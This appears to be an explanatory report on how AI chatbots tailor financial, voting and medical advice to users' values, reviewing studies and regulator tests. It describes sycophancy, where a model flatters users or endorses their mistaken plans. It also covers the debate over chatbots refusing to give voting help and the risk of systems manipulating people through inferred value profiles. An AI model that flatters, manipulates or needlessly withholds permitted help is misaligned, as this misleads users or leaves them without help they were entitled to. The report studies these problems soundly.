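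Some studies are more favourable to the models. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues concluded that 32 models generally gave suitable advice to 64 invented investors. The investors differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, but not in income, debts or time horizon, so the study can't show whether the models take account of those. In an earlier study, *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected the client's capacity for risk but changed little with the client's time horizon.

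Reliance on a few traits isn't unique to language models either. In *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, Scherer and Lehner collected recommendations for 151,200 types of investor from a large American robo-adviser, an automated service that builds portfolios from a questionnaire. The investment goal and time horizon had the most influence on the recommended share of equities. Such a service would probably give the retirement saver and the house buyer different advice, but it might give too little weight to how each of them feels about losses.

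### What clients leave out

Advice that follows a client's stated risk tolerance can fail them even if they were sincere. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and answers to a single questionnaire item are unstable. Risk tolerance is also only a preference. The house buyer may enjoy taking risks but care far more about giving their children a settled home, in which case a portfolio full of shares would match the preference but not the value.

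Ross and Lo's models received a full profile, but people often give less detail when they write their own requests. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, and kept 952 of the responses. People described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount. Choukhmane and colleagues then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22, updating the requests as their age, income and savings changed.

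GPT-5.2 compensated for some of the missing information. Only 6% of people mentioned needing accessible cash, but 84% of the answers addressed it, usually by recommending an emergency fund. The recommended equity share also fell with age after 45, so the model's advice didn't depend on stated risk tolerance alone.

In other respects, GPT-5.2 relied on rules of thumb. It recommended round-number savings rates, and told people who had lost their jobs to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. The advice on spending improved when the request was more structured, gave full details of the person's finances and explicitly mentioned planning over a lifetime, so the weaker advice was partly due to what people had left out of their requests.

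The model also responded to the client's gender, which it should probably have ignored. It recommended a larger share of diversified equities to men than to women. About a third of the gap remained when the researchers gave it identical requests labelled as coming from a man or a woman. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

A good adviser asks for missing information. Ross and Lo report that Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, found that models could draw out clients' preferences about as well as human advisers, but that their advice could go wrong when they misunderstood those preferences. FCNB expects human advisers to ask more questions when a client's answers don't fit together, such as when someone with little investment knowledge says they would accept a high level of risk. The models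 couldn't do this in Ross and Lo's test because they had to produce a portfolio straight away. In the house buyer's case, asking when they need the money would be enough.

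## Do chatbots recommend the party that fits a voter's priorities?

Testers have a firmer standard for judging voting advice than investment advice. No formula settles which portfolio the house buyer should hold, so Ross and Lo could only look for signs that a model had neglected part of a client's situation. In elections, parties state their positions publicly, and voters can say where they stand on an issue and how much it matters to them. Voting advice applications, websites where people respond to policy statements and see which parties are closest to them, also publish their matching rules. The best known are StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany.

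*Don't ask AI for election advice* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports a Dutch survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, and another 18.6% said they might. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 5.9% and 9.9%.

### Matching a voter to a party

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, measure how well a party fits a voter by their congruence:

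congruence = −(sum over all issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

In the study, voters place themselves from 1 to 11 on each issue and rate its importance from 1 to 5. A voter who agrees with a party on everything has a congruence of zero with it. Each disagreement makes the figure more negative, especially on issues the voter rates as important.

Suppose a voter leans towards lower taxes (8), is fairly open to immigration (4) and puts the climate ahead of economic growth (3). Immigration matters most to them and taxes least.

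| Issue | Importance | Voter | Party P | Party Q | Importance × distance, P | Importance × distance, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Immigration | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Climate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | 18 | 14 |

The voter's congruence is −18 with P and −14 with Q, so Q fits better. Without the weights, the voter would be 4 points from P and 6 from Q, so P would fit better. An adviser who knew this voter's opinions but not their priorities would therefore recommend the wrong party.

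The formula uses policy preferences, not the values behind them. One person might want less immigration because they value security, and another because they worry about the wages of people they care for. The formula treats them alike, so it can test decision alignment but not reason alignment.

### Two parties on top in the Netherlands

Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It used statements from two voting advice applications to build voter profiles that fitted each party, then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Some parties, including the Christian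 Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

News reports give different numbers of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament. Parliament had 15 parties, so that would make 3,000, but Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The authority's later summary, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), gives no number. Both news reports could be right if the authority built 1,500 profiles from each of the two applications, but that is a guess.

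If every party had the same number of profiles, an adviser who always named the party each profile belonged to would put PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in two cases out of 15, or 13%. The chatbots did so in over 56% of cases, so at least 43% of their first choices went to one of these two parties for profiles that belonged to a different party. For the chatbot that named them first in over 80% of cases, the share is at least two-thirds.

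Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which chatbots recommend one party on each side to most of the profiles from that side and almost never recommend parties in the centre. Joost van der Burgt, a project manager at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick a party that seems a safe choice for the voter's side and fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. A party's familiarity can't fully explain the effect, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often.

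### Gemini's advice to 6,022 Germans

Atkinson and Saproza tested voting advice using a survey conducted after Germany's 2025 federal election. They kept the 6,022 respondents who had voted. Each had given a position on taxes, immigration and climate, and had rated how important each issue was. The researchers uploaded these answers to Gemini 3 Flash in tables of 20 people and told it to fill in the one party each person should vote for.

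They compared its choices with those of an expert rule, which applies the congruence formula to seven parties. The parties' positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on similar scales.

Gemini chose the same party as the expert rule for 68% of the voters. Compared with their actual votes, its advice would have raised congruence for just over half of them and lowered it for just over 12%. For just over a third, it recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain in congruence was 7.84 points, equivalent to moving about a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

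Matching the expert rule is the harder test. In the example, someone who voted for P and was advised to vote for Q would gain 4 points, even if a third party suited them better than either.

The predicted gain was 43% higher for the voters least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Individual gains varied widely around these averages, and interest, education, age, gender, class and the party people had voted for together explained only 9% of the variation.

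Gemini also favoured some parties. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the expert rule recommended it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). Only 15% said they had voted for the party. About a third of the gap between 15% and 29% therefore comes from matching people on these three issues, and the rest from Gemini. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2% of the voters, compared with 5% for the expert rule.

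When Gemini recommended a different party from the rule, it usually chose one on the same side of politics. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the rule had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most people the rule had matched with Die Linke were given the centre-left SPD instead. The main exception was a sizeable group the rule had matched with the SPD, to whom Gemini recommended the CDU/CSU.

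When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole exercise, 15% of the voters got a different party, although each party's share of the recommendations hardly changed. They reasonably take the stable shares as reassurance that the party biases aren't due to chance. But an individual voter who asks again has about a one in seven chance of getting a different party.

The paper is unclear about whether Gemini's input included the party each person had voted for. It lists the vote among the columns kept while preparing the tables, but says elsewhere that Gemini received only people's preferences and priorities. If Gemini did receive the votes, it could have copied some of them, which would make its advice look closer to people's own choices than it was. It can't have copied most of them, since nearly two-thirds of its recommendations differed from the actual vote.

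### Did the priorities make a difference?

Gemini may have agreed with the expert rule in 68% of cases without using the importance ratings. A voter who is close to one party on all three issues gets the same match with or without weights. A model that ignored priorities could agree with the rule for many voters and be wrong mainly for people like the one in the example.

A matched-case test would settle this. Suppose the voter in the example keeps the same opinions but swaps the importance of taxes and immigration, so that taxes count for 5 and immigration for 2. The weighted distance from P falls from 18 to 9 and the distance from Q rises from 14 to 26, so the recommendation should change from Q to P. Testers could pick real voters for whom such a swap changes the best match, then count how often the chatbot's advice changes too. This would measure directional concordance, and the prediction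 would be much clearer than Basu's for medical advice because the formula gives exactly when the answer should change.

An explicit rule can also help locate the cause of a wrong recommendation. For example, Gemini might have the parties' positions wrong. If it rates the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the specialists do, it will recommend the AfD to more opponents of immigration. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier research in which language models had difficulty placing German parties where the parties place themselves.

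Alternatively, Gemini might have the positions right but combine them differently. Some political scientists argue that voters prefer parties firmly on their side of an issue to the parties closest to them. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 11 with a midpoint of 6, a voter is at 8 on immigration, one party is also at 8 and another is at 11. The congruence formula favours the party at 8 because it matches the voter's position. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, so it favours the party at 11, which scores 2 × 5 = 10, over the party at 8, which scores 2 × 2 = 4. A model that applied this rule would recommend parties further from the centre to moderate voters, much as the chatbots did in both countries.

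Testers could separate these explanations by asking the model to place every party on the same scales, then applying the formula to its placements. If the results match the model's recommendations, its placements are wrong, or at least differ from the specialists'. If they don't match, the model is weighing the issues by some other rule, which the voter has no way of knowing.

### Why the two tests can both be right

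One test suggests that chatbots are unfit to advise voters, while the other suggests that most voters would end up closer to their party by following the advice. The results differ partly because the tests used different mixes of voters. The Dutch authority built profiles for every party, so small parties counted as much as large ones. The German sample had far more people who suited large parties, because such people are more common.

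If a chatbot is bad at recommending small parties, its score depends heavily on how many of the test profiles belong with them. For example, a chatbot might name the right party for 75% of the people who belong with a large party, but for only 10% of those who belong with a small one. If 90% of real voters belong with large parties, it will be right for 68.5% of voters (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 10). But if a tester builds equal numbers of profiles for each of five large parties and ten small ones, the same chatbot will be right for only 32% of profiles. The 68.5% figure is a better guide to how many voters would get suitable advice, while the 32% figure is a better guide to whether the advice is fair to small parties and the people who agree with them.

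The German task was also easier. Gemini had to choose among seven parties from three numerical positions, while the Dutch chatbots had more than twice as many parties to choose from and longer lists of statements to interpret. Much of the favorable German result depends on comparing the advice with people's actual votes, which often go to parties some distance from their best match on the three issues, whereas the Dutch authority compared the advice with the party behind each profile.

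In both countries' tests, chatbots usually placed voters correctly on the left or the right, but they recommended one party to too many of the voters on that side. That might be good enough for someone who only wants to know which side they are on, but a Christian Democrat who is told to vote for Geert Wilders, the PVV's leader, has received bad advice.

Gemini 3 Flash is newer than the models in the Dutch test, which may also have helped. But problems continued into 2026. Researchers tested several leading chatbots in February and March and then advised against using them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). The Dutch authority warned in March that chatbots ignored local parties ahead of the municipal elections, according to NL Times' *voting aid*.

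### What three issues leave out

A vote that is more congruent with someone's views on taxes, immigration and climate isn't necessarily a better one. The left-wing BSW, for example, campaigned against sending weapons to Ukraine, which none of the three issues covers. Someone who chose the party for that reason would appear to have voted badly, and advice to switch could count as a gain. This might explain why BSW voters stood to gain about 10 points more than similar CDU/CSU voters, and Die Linke voters about 9.5 points more. Some may have misjudged their party's positions, but others probably cared about something the study's survey questions didn't measure.

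Atkinson and Saproza present congruence as an initial test and acknowledge that people have many other reasons for choosing a party. They mention the damage to the FDP from its time in an unpopular coalition, and the stigma of voting for the AfD. Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a guide to voting advice applications, adds trust, the politicians themselves, ideology and possible coalitions. Voters may also think tactically. A German party normally needs 5% of the party vote to win a proportional share of seats, so someone might reasonably pass over the party closest to their views if it is likely to fall short.

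Voting advice applications share this weakness, although they cover more issues, with about 30 statements in the Dutch ones and 38 in Wahl-O-Mat. Their designers also decide in advance which issues to include. A chatbot could do better, since a voter can begin with whatever matters most to them, whether that is Ukraine, the local hospital or a dislike of one party leader. Neither study tested this. The German voters never talked to Gemini, so they could not tell it what else they cared about.

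### Do developers let chatbots recommend a party?

Chatbots often recommend a party, even when their policies discourage it. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States, OpenAI said that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. A year later, ChatGPT was among the chatbots that gave the Dutch authority voting advice. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, a Dutch newsroom's test from the same month, found that Microsoft's Copilot declined to advise, but ChatGPT recommended the centrist party D66, giving as its reason that D66 had recently been in government, which is unrelated to what the voter wants.

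Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried were usually willing to recommend a party when pressed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise reports that developers' measures against voting advice often fail. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that the safeguards were easy to get around in all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini was later willing to advise thousands of Germans, but this doesn't contradict the Brookings result. The quizzes were about the chatbot's own opinions, and a developer could forbid a chatbot from giving those while allowing it to match voters with parties.

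The Dutch authority wants developers to block all voting advice. Van der Burgt compares requests for it to questions about improvised weapons, which chatbots already refuse to answer. The government has mostly relied on persuasion. In Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), the interior minister reports talks with Anthropic and OpenAI about reliable election information. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the minister said that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk systems used to influence how people vote, but that national law gives the government too little power over other chatbots people use for voting advice.

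The comparison with weapons is weak, because refusing to explain how to make a bomb does very little harm to an honest user, while refusing to help with voting could do more. This is especially true for people who know little about politics, who gained the most in the German study. Voting advice applications don't reach many of these people, since the typical user of such applications is young, well educated and already interested in politics.

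A chatbot could help these voters without choosing a party for them. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who don't understand a statement in Wahl-O-Mat click an answer at random, and that a chatbot can explain the terms. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using the chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, answers questions about parties using their manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't address the point. Naomi Kamoen at Tilburg University has helped develop a more cautious chatbot, which explains election statements using only answers that researchers have written.

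Developers could combine such explanations with a published formula. The chatbot would help the voter work out their positions and priorities, and the formula would then rank the parties. The voter in the example could see that Q came first because of immigration, and that P would overtake it if taxes mattered more to them.

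## Can a model learn a person's values and apply them to new questions?

A voter can rate the importance of three issues in a minute, but few people would do this before every question they ask a chatbot. An assistant that already knew someone's values could apply them to different decisions over time, such as whether to accept a job offer or which medical treatment to choose. It would have to work out what the person values, and then what those values imply for a new question. Models currently seem better at applying stated values than at inferring values from a person's behaviour.

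### Four ways to find out what someone values

Asking people what they value is the most direct method, and the questions can focus on the decision at hand. But people don't always know the answer. The woman whose leukaemia returned before her grandchild's birth couldn't have said straight away how she weighed extra time against the risks of treatment. Answers also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

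A questionnaire such as Schwartz's covers values that might never come up in conversation, but its questions are about life in general. A high score for caring doesn't show whether someone would give up a particular job for a particular partner. Few people will fill in 57 items before asking a chatbot to do a small task, such as buying a fruit basket.

A model can try to infer a person's values from their past choices and messages, which takes no extra effort from them. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month, and had a model use the conversations to predict their answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. The predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, possibly because people don't mention customs they take for granted. Thirteen of the 20 ended the study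 convinced that AI can understand human values, but their belief isn't evidence that the model's predictions were accurate.

People also present themselves differently to different people. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a tool that infers values from someone's messages and shows how those values vary between relationships. A model that read only a person's work email might conclude that they cared mostly about deadlines.

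Guessing from demographic group is the easiest method and usually the least informative. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values contained more information about how they would rate things than their demographics did. Descriptions that a model wrote from people's past ratings kept at least 70% of the useful information in those ratings. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier had models judge people's preferences from personas (short descriptions of the people). The models' judgments agreed poorly and inconsistently with those of the people themselves. But when the models could also report how certain they were, they did better than human judges on the cases they were most certain about. A model's guesses can therefore still be useful if it reports how certain it is of each one.

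### When a value and a habit go together

Past choices can have several explanations. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the person wants a say in their treatment, or that they like family doctors. If the person later needs a surgeon, the two conclusions lead to different advice.

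The benchmark is designed to create this ambiguity. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user has made between AI tools. In one set, the user always picks legal software that avoids harm and sends frequent updates over software that corrects past errors and sends few. The model then has to predict the user's choice when the harm-avoiding tool sends few updates and the error-correcting tool sends many. If it predicts the harm-avoiding tool, it has followed the value, and if it predicts the tool with frequent updates, it has followed the superficial feature.

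The researchers ran the test on nine models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with eleven values and 20 pairs of superficial features. The models followed the value 30% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and giving the models 40 examples helped no more than giving them five. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they focused on the superficial features when reasoning.

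### Was the value the better inference?

A score below chance looks like a failure, but the examples give no reason to favour the value. The value and the feature predict every one of the user's choices equally well. In the terms of probability theory:

odds after the examples = odds before × (chance of these choices if the value drives them ÷ chance if the feature drives them)

The ratio in brackets is 1, so the odds don't change, however many examples the model reads. This may be why extra examples didn't help. It is also quite reasonable to think, before reading any examples, that someone choosing software cares how often it interrupts them.

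Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than raw scores. They had people check that the options expressed the intended values, but these people didn't do the main task, so there is no human score to compare with the 30%.

When the researchers told the models to follow the user's underlying values over conflicting shallow preferences, the rate rose only to 33%. But when they told the models which value the user put first, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. That task was easier, because it included no examples of a superficial preference to distract the models. Still, the results suggest that the models can recognise what a value implies once they know it, but have trouble working out which value the user holds.

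The test is also a worst case, as the researchers say. In real life, a value and a superficial feature rarely go together 40 times in a row, and one exception can be very informative. Suppose people follow whatever drives their choices nine times out of ten. A model thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient cares about explanations and a 70% chance that they just like family doctors. Then the patient picks a surgeon who explains everything over a family doctor who doesn't. The chance that explanations are what matters should rise to:

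(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

An assistant needn't wait for such a choice, because it can ask the patient why they picked those doctors.

All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and no results for newer models seem to be available, so the 30% figure may well be out of date. But since the larger models did no better than the smaller ones, it would be risky to assume that general progress has solved the problem.

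### From a profile to a recommendation

Poole and Jahanbakhsh took people's values from a questionnaire, which avoids the difficulty of inferring them. They had value profiles for 959 people from a nationally representative US sample and chose 152 that differed as much as possible. Each of the nineteen values was the highest for eight of these people. They also had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict and both sides are defensible, including the residency dilemma.

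Only some of a person's values bear on any one question. A language model therefore gives each value a relevance score: 1 if the value is central to the question, 0.5 if it is partly relevant and 0 if it is irrelevant. The method multiplies this by the user's centred score for the value:

priority for this question = user's score × relevance

Suppose the person with the job offer has the following scores.

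| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring for those close) | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Achievement | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The method steers the advice towards the two values with the highest products, here benevolence and security. It can also mark achievement as a lower priority, because achievement is relevant but the user rates it below their own average. If no value is relevant, as with a request to convert miles to kilometres, the method does not change the answer.

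Taken literally, the formula ranks irrelevant values above relevant ones that the user rates below average, because an irrelevant value has a product of zero and the others have negative products. If a question raises only values that the user rates below average, the method would pick two irrelevant values. Ranking only the relevant values would fix most of this, but if two values had equal negative scores, multiplication would still put the partly relevant one ahead of the central one.

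### Three ways to steer the answer

The simplest way to use the chosen values is to give the model written instructions, called a prompt. In their prompt, the researchers named and defined the two values, told the model to make its recommendation consistent with them, and listed up to two other relevant values to treat as less important.

Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations. As a model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the activations for answers that express a value with those for answers that don't, which gave them a direction for each value. They then added the directions for the chosen values as the model wrote its answer:

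new activations = old activations + strength × (direction for benevolence + direction for security)

Fine-tuning means training the model further. For each value, the researchers trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on pairs of answers, one that expressed the value and one that didn't. The training made answers that expressed the value more likely and left the original model unchanged, so a developer can combine the adapters for whichever two values are relevant to a question.

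Both methods assume that the effects of two values simply add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that conflicting values might partly cancel each other out or interact in unexpected ways.

### How closely the advice followed the profile

To score each answer, another model rated how strongly it expressed each relevant value. The researchers then compared the order of these ratings with the order in the user's profile. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n values and no ties, it is:

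rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

For the job offer, an answer that stressed benevolence most, achievement next and security least would have the last two in the wrong order. It would score 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A GPT-4o judge rated the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

| What the researchers added | Rank correlation | Judged logic |
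|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage of selected values over the full profile to focusing on what matters for the question and contrasting it with what matters less. The contrast may account for most of the advantage. When they removed the lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, almost the same as the full profile's 0.292. A model apparently needs information about what the user would give up as well as what they want.

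Even 0.52 is only about the score of the answer that put achievement ahead of security. The measure also penalises a mistake about the top two values no more than a mistake about the bottom two, although the top two usually matter more to the decision. The best method scored 0.41 out of 1, and the unmodified model 0.22, on a measure of whether the answer's strongest value was the user's highest relevant one. Human readers noticed only a slight change from prompting, rating the selected values 4.62 out of 6 in the tailored answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones.

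The loss of logic may be smaller than it appears in the table. People who rated a sample of the answers gave the best method 3.88 and the unmodified model 4.10. The more technical methods may not always be worth the extra work. For another small model, Qwen3-8B, prompting alone reached 0.54, and adding fine-tuning raised this only to 0.59. Prompting raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 0.06 to 0.35. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones now in use, which might follow such instructions better.

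The scores measure which values an answer expresses, so they are closer to reason alignment than to decision alignment. The researchers say they aren't trying to predict what users would choose. An answer could score well for its warm words about the partner and still recommend the wrong city.

### Why achievement and power were hardest to express

The best method reached a correlation of 0.61 for users whose top value was protecting nature, but only 0.43 for those whose top value was achievement and 0.41 for those whose top value was power over other people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that this is because the model gives caring, cautious advice by default, which conflicts with favouring status or control. GPT-4o may have a similar default, since it often mentioned achievement and power in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

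This explanation fits power better than achievement. Before any tailoring, the correlation was −0.04 for users who put power over people first and 0.24 for those who put nature first. Tailoring then added 0.45 for the first group and 0.37 for the second, so the model adapted at least as much to people who value power, but it started further from their values. For achievement, tailoring added 0.32, less than the average of 0.39, so achievement seems harder to steer towards.

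The judge may have contributed to the lower logic scores for such advice. Even when the researchers changed only the prompt, answers steered towards personal values scored 3.68 for logic, against 3.86 for those steered towards social values. The researchers suspect that the judge was marking down the values rather than the reasoning.

The caring default also contrasts with Chen and colleagues' finding that models favoured growth over connection. The two studies tested different models, and one took its dilemmas from Reddit forums while the other used dilemmas written to be balanced. A developer therefore has to test a model to find out which users its default serves worst. With the caring default, an ambitious user could fill in the whole questionnaire and still get advice that fitted them less well than it would fit someone who puts other people first.

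### Predicting the wishes of someone who can't answer

Inferring a person's values matters most when nobody can ask them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her by tube. Relatives are a poor guide even when they agree. In studies of cases where the best treatment is unclear, they guess what a patient would want only slightly better than chance.

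*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes an earlier idea that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey the public about hypothetical treatments, then predict an incapacitated patient's choice from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that even a correct prediction would be based on what similar people want rather than on the patient's own reasons.

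Earp and colleagues respond to this objection with a personalised version. They would fine-tune a language model on material from S herself, such as emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires and choices in games designed to reveal trade-offs. Her relatives' answers could fill some gaps. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how much say she would want her family to have, and how strongly she would feel about each.

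Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor fails whether or not S left evidence of her wishes. If she once messaged a friend that she would never want to live like this, her family should read the message itself and see when and why she wrote it. Fine-tuning strips out that context, so a joke may count as much as a considered view. If S wrote nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training but still sounds like her. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that finds a patient's relevant statements, quotes them word for word, and leaves her family and doctors to interpret them.

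This is a strong argument against a predictor that gives only a verdict. It is weaker when the evidence is indirect, such as hundreds of messages that never mention tube feeding but show how S weighed independence against safety. A search tool could find these messages, but the relatives would still have to combine them, and relatives are not good at predicting patients' wishes. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, imagine a predictor that cites a dated email as its reason. A model can invent such a reason, so the family would need the search tool to check it.

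Nobody has built the full system yet. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a prototype of a simpler kind, based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. According to Earp and colleagues, its predictions were correct up to 70.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as relatives or better. They also report that two earlier critics of their proposal helped develop it. The significance of that accuracy depends on how much patients agree with one another. If 65% of people would refuse a treatment, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 65% of the time without using any information about the individual patient.

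Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a model predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy after reading interviews with them. Marchegiani objects that this model had each interview in its prompt, whereas the predictor would have to learn from years of scattered material through fine-tuning. The study is better evidence for interviewing people while they can still answer than for reconstructing their wishes from old emails.

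Testing a model that predicts patients' preferences is difficult because a patient who can no longer make decisions can't confirm the result. Earp and colleagues suggest asking competent people about hypothetical situations and comparing their answers with the predictions. This is probably the best test available, but it can't show whether those people would feel the same once they were ill. Critics point out that social media posts present a curated version of a person. One reply is that formal planning for future care has a similar problem, since people may stress family or religion and play down their wish for personal freedom.

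Relying on a prediction is much harder to justify when the person can speak for themselves. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the predictor draft someone's instructions for future care while that person can still correct the draft. For everyday decisions, a chatbot could likewise ask users to confirm its guess about their values before it recommends anything.

### Who else could use the profile?

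A recruiter who had a candidate's value profile could tailor the description of the job in the other city. If the candidate put caring first, the recruiter could describe it as a way to provide for their partner, and if the candidate put achievement first, as a promotion. Both descriptions might be true, so the candidate would have little reason to suspect anything. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

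Companies have long analysed people's messages and clicks to target adverts and keep them engaged. As *Value Faces* points out, this used to require complex models that only the platforms could build and run, whereas a language model can interpret ordinary messages without special training. Deleting a stored profile gives users little protection if the company keeps the conversations, because a model can produce the profile again.

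*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed people what a model had inferred about them from their ChatGPT histories. Whether they found an inference acceptable depended on what it was, how the system had produced it, whether the platform kept it and who else received it. The controls they wanted included preventing an inference, correcting it and restricting its use.

A questionnaire has an advantage here because people almost always know when they are filling one in. Messages also contain other people's secrets, and S's friends never agreed to let a model read what they wrote to her. Earp and colleagues suggest running an open model on a local computer so that the data can stay there. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but whoever controlled the computer could still misuse the profile.

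Letting users correct their profiles improves the advice, but it also makes the profiles more useful to anyone who wants to manipulate those users. Users therefore need both a way to fix mistakes and limits on what a company may do with their profiles. For a single decision, a chatbot can avoid much of the risk by asking one or two questions about what matters to the user and not storing the answers.

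## Does respecting a user's values mean agreeing with the user?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that family matters more to them than anything else. Their brother missed their mother's birthday, and they paste in his text about it. They say he obviously doesn't care about her and that they are leaving him out of the family Christmas. They want help tonight writing a furious message to tell him so.

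This person has brought a factual belief, a plan, a momentary wish and a value, and each can be mistaken in a different way.

| What the user brings | In this case | How it can be mistaken | What a good adviser might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | The brother doesn't care about their mother | It may be false | His text says he was on a night shift and asks how to make it up to her |
| Plan | Leave him out of Christmas | It may not achieve what the person wants | Their mother would spend Christmas without her son |
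| Momentary wish | Send a furious message tonight | They may regret it tomorrow | Write it now, but read it again in the morning before sending it |
| Value | Family comes first | They may rank it differently after more thought | Nothing against it, since it is the reason for the rest of the advice |

The adviser contradicts the user three times for the sake of what the user cares about most. A different user might say that, after years of neglect by their brother, their own peace of mind now comes first. The adviser should still mention the night shift, but a Christmas without the brother might then be a sensible plan.

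It can be hard to tell a wish from a value. "I don't want to see him this year" might express a passing mood or a conclusion the person reached over a decade, and an adviser who can't tell should ask.

### When agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. In the table's terms, a sycophantic model endorses a belief, plan or wish because it is the user's, even though it conflicts with the facts or the user's own values. It isn't sycophantic to agree with a good plan, or to recommend the gentler treatment to a patient who puts comfort first, even though that advice also depends on what the patient said.

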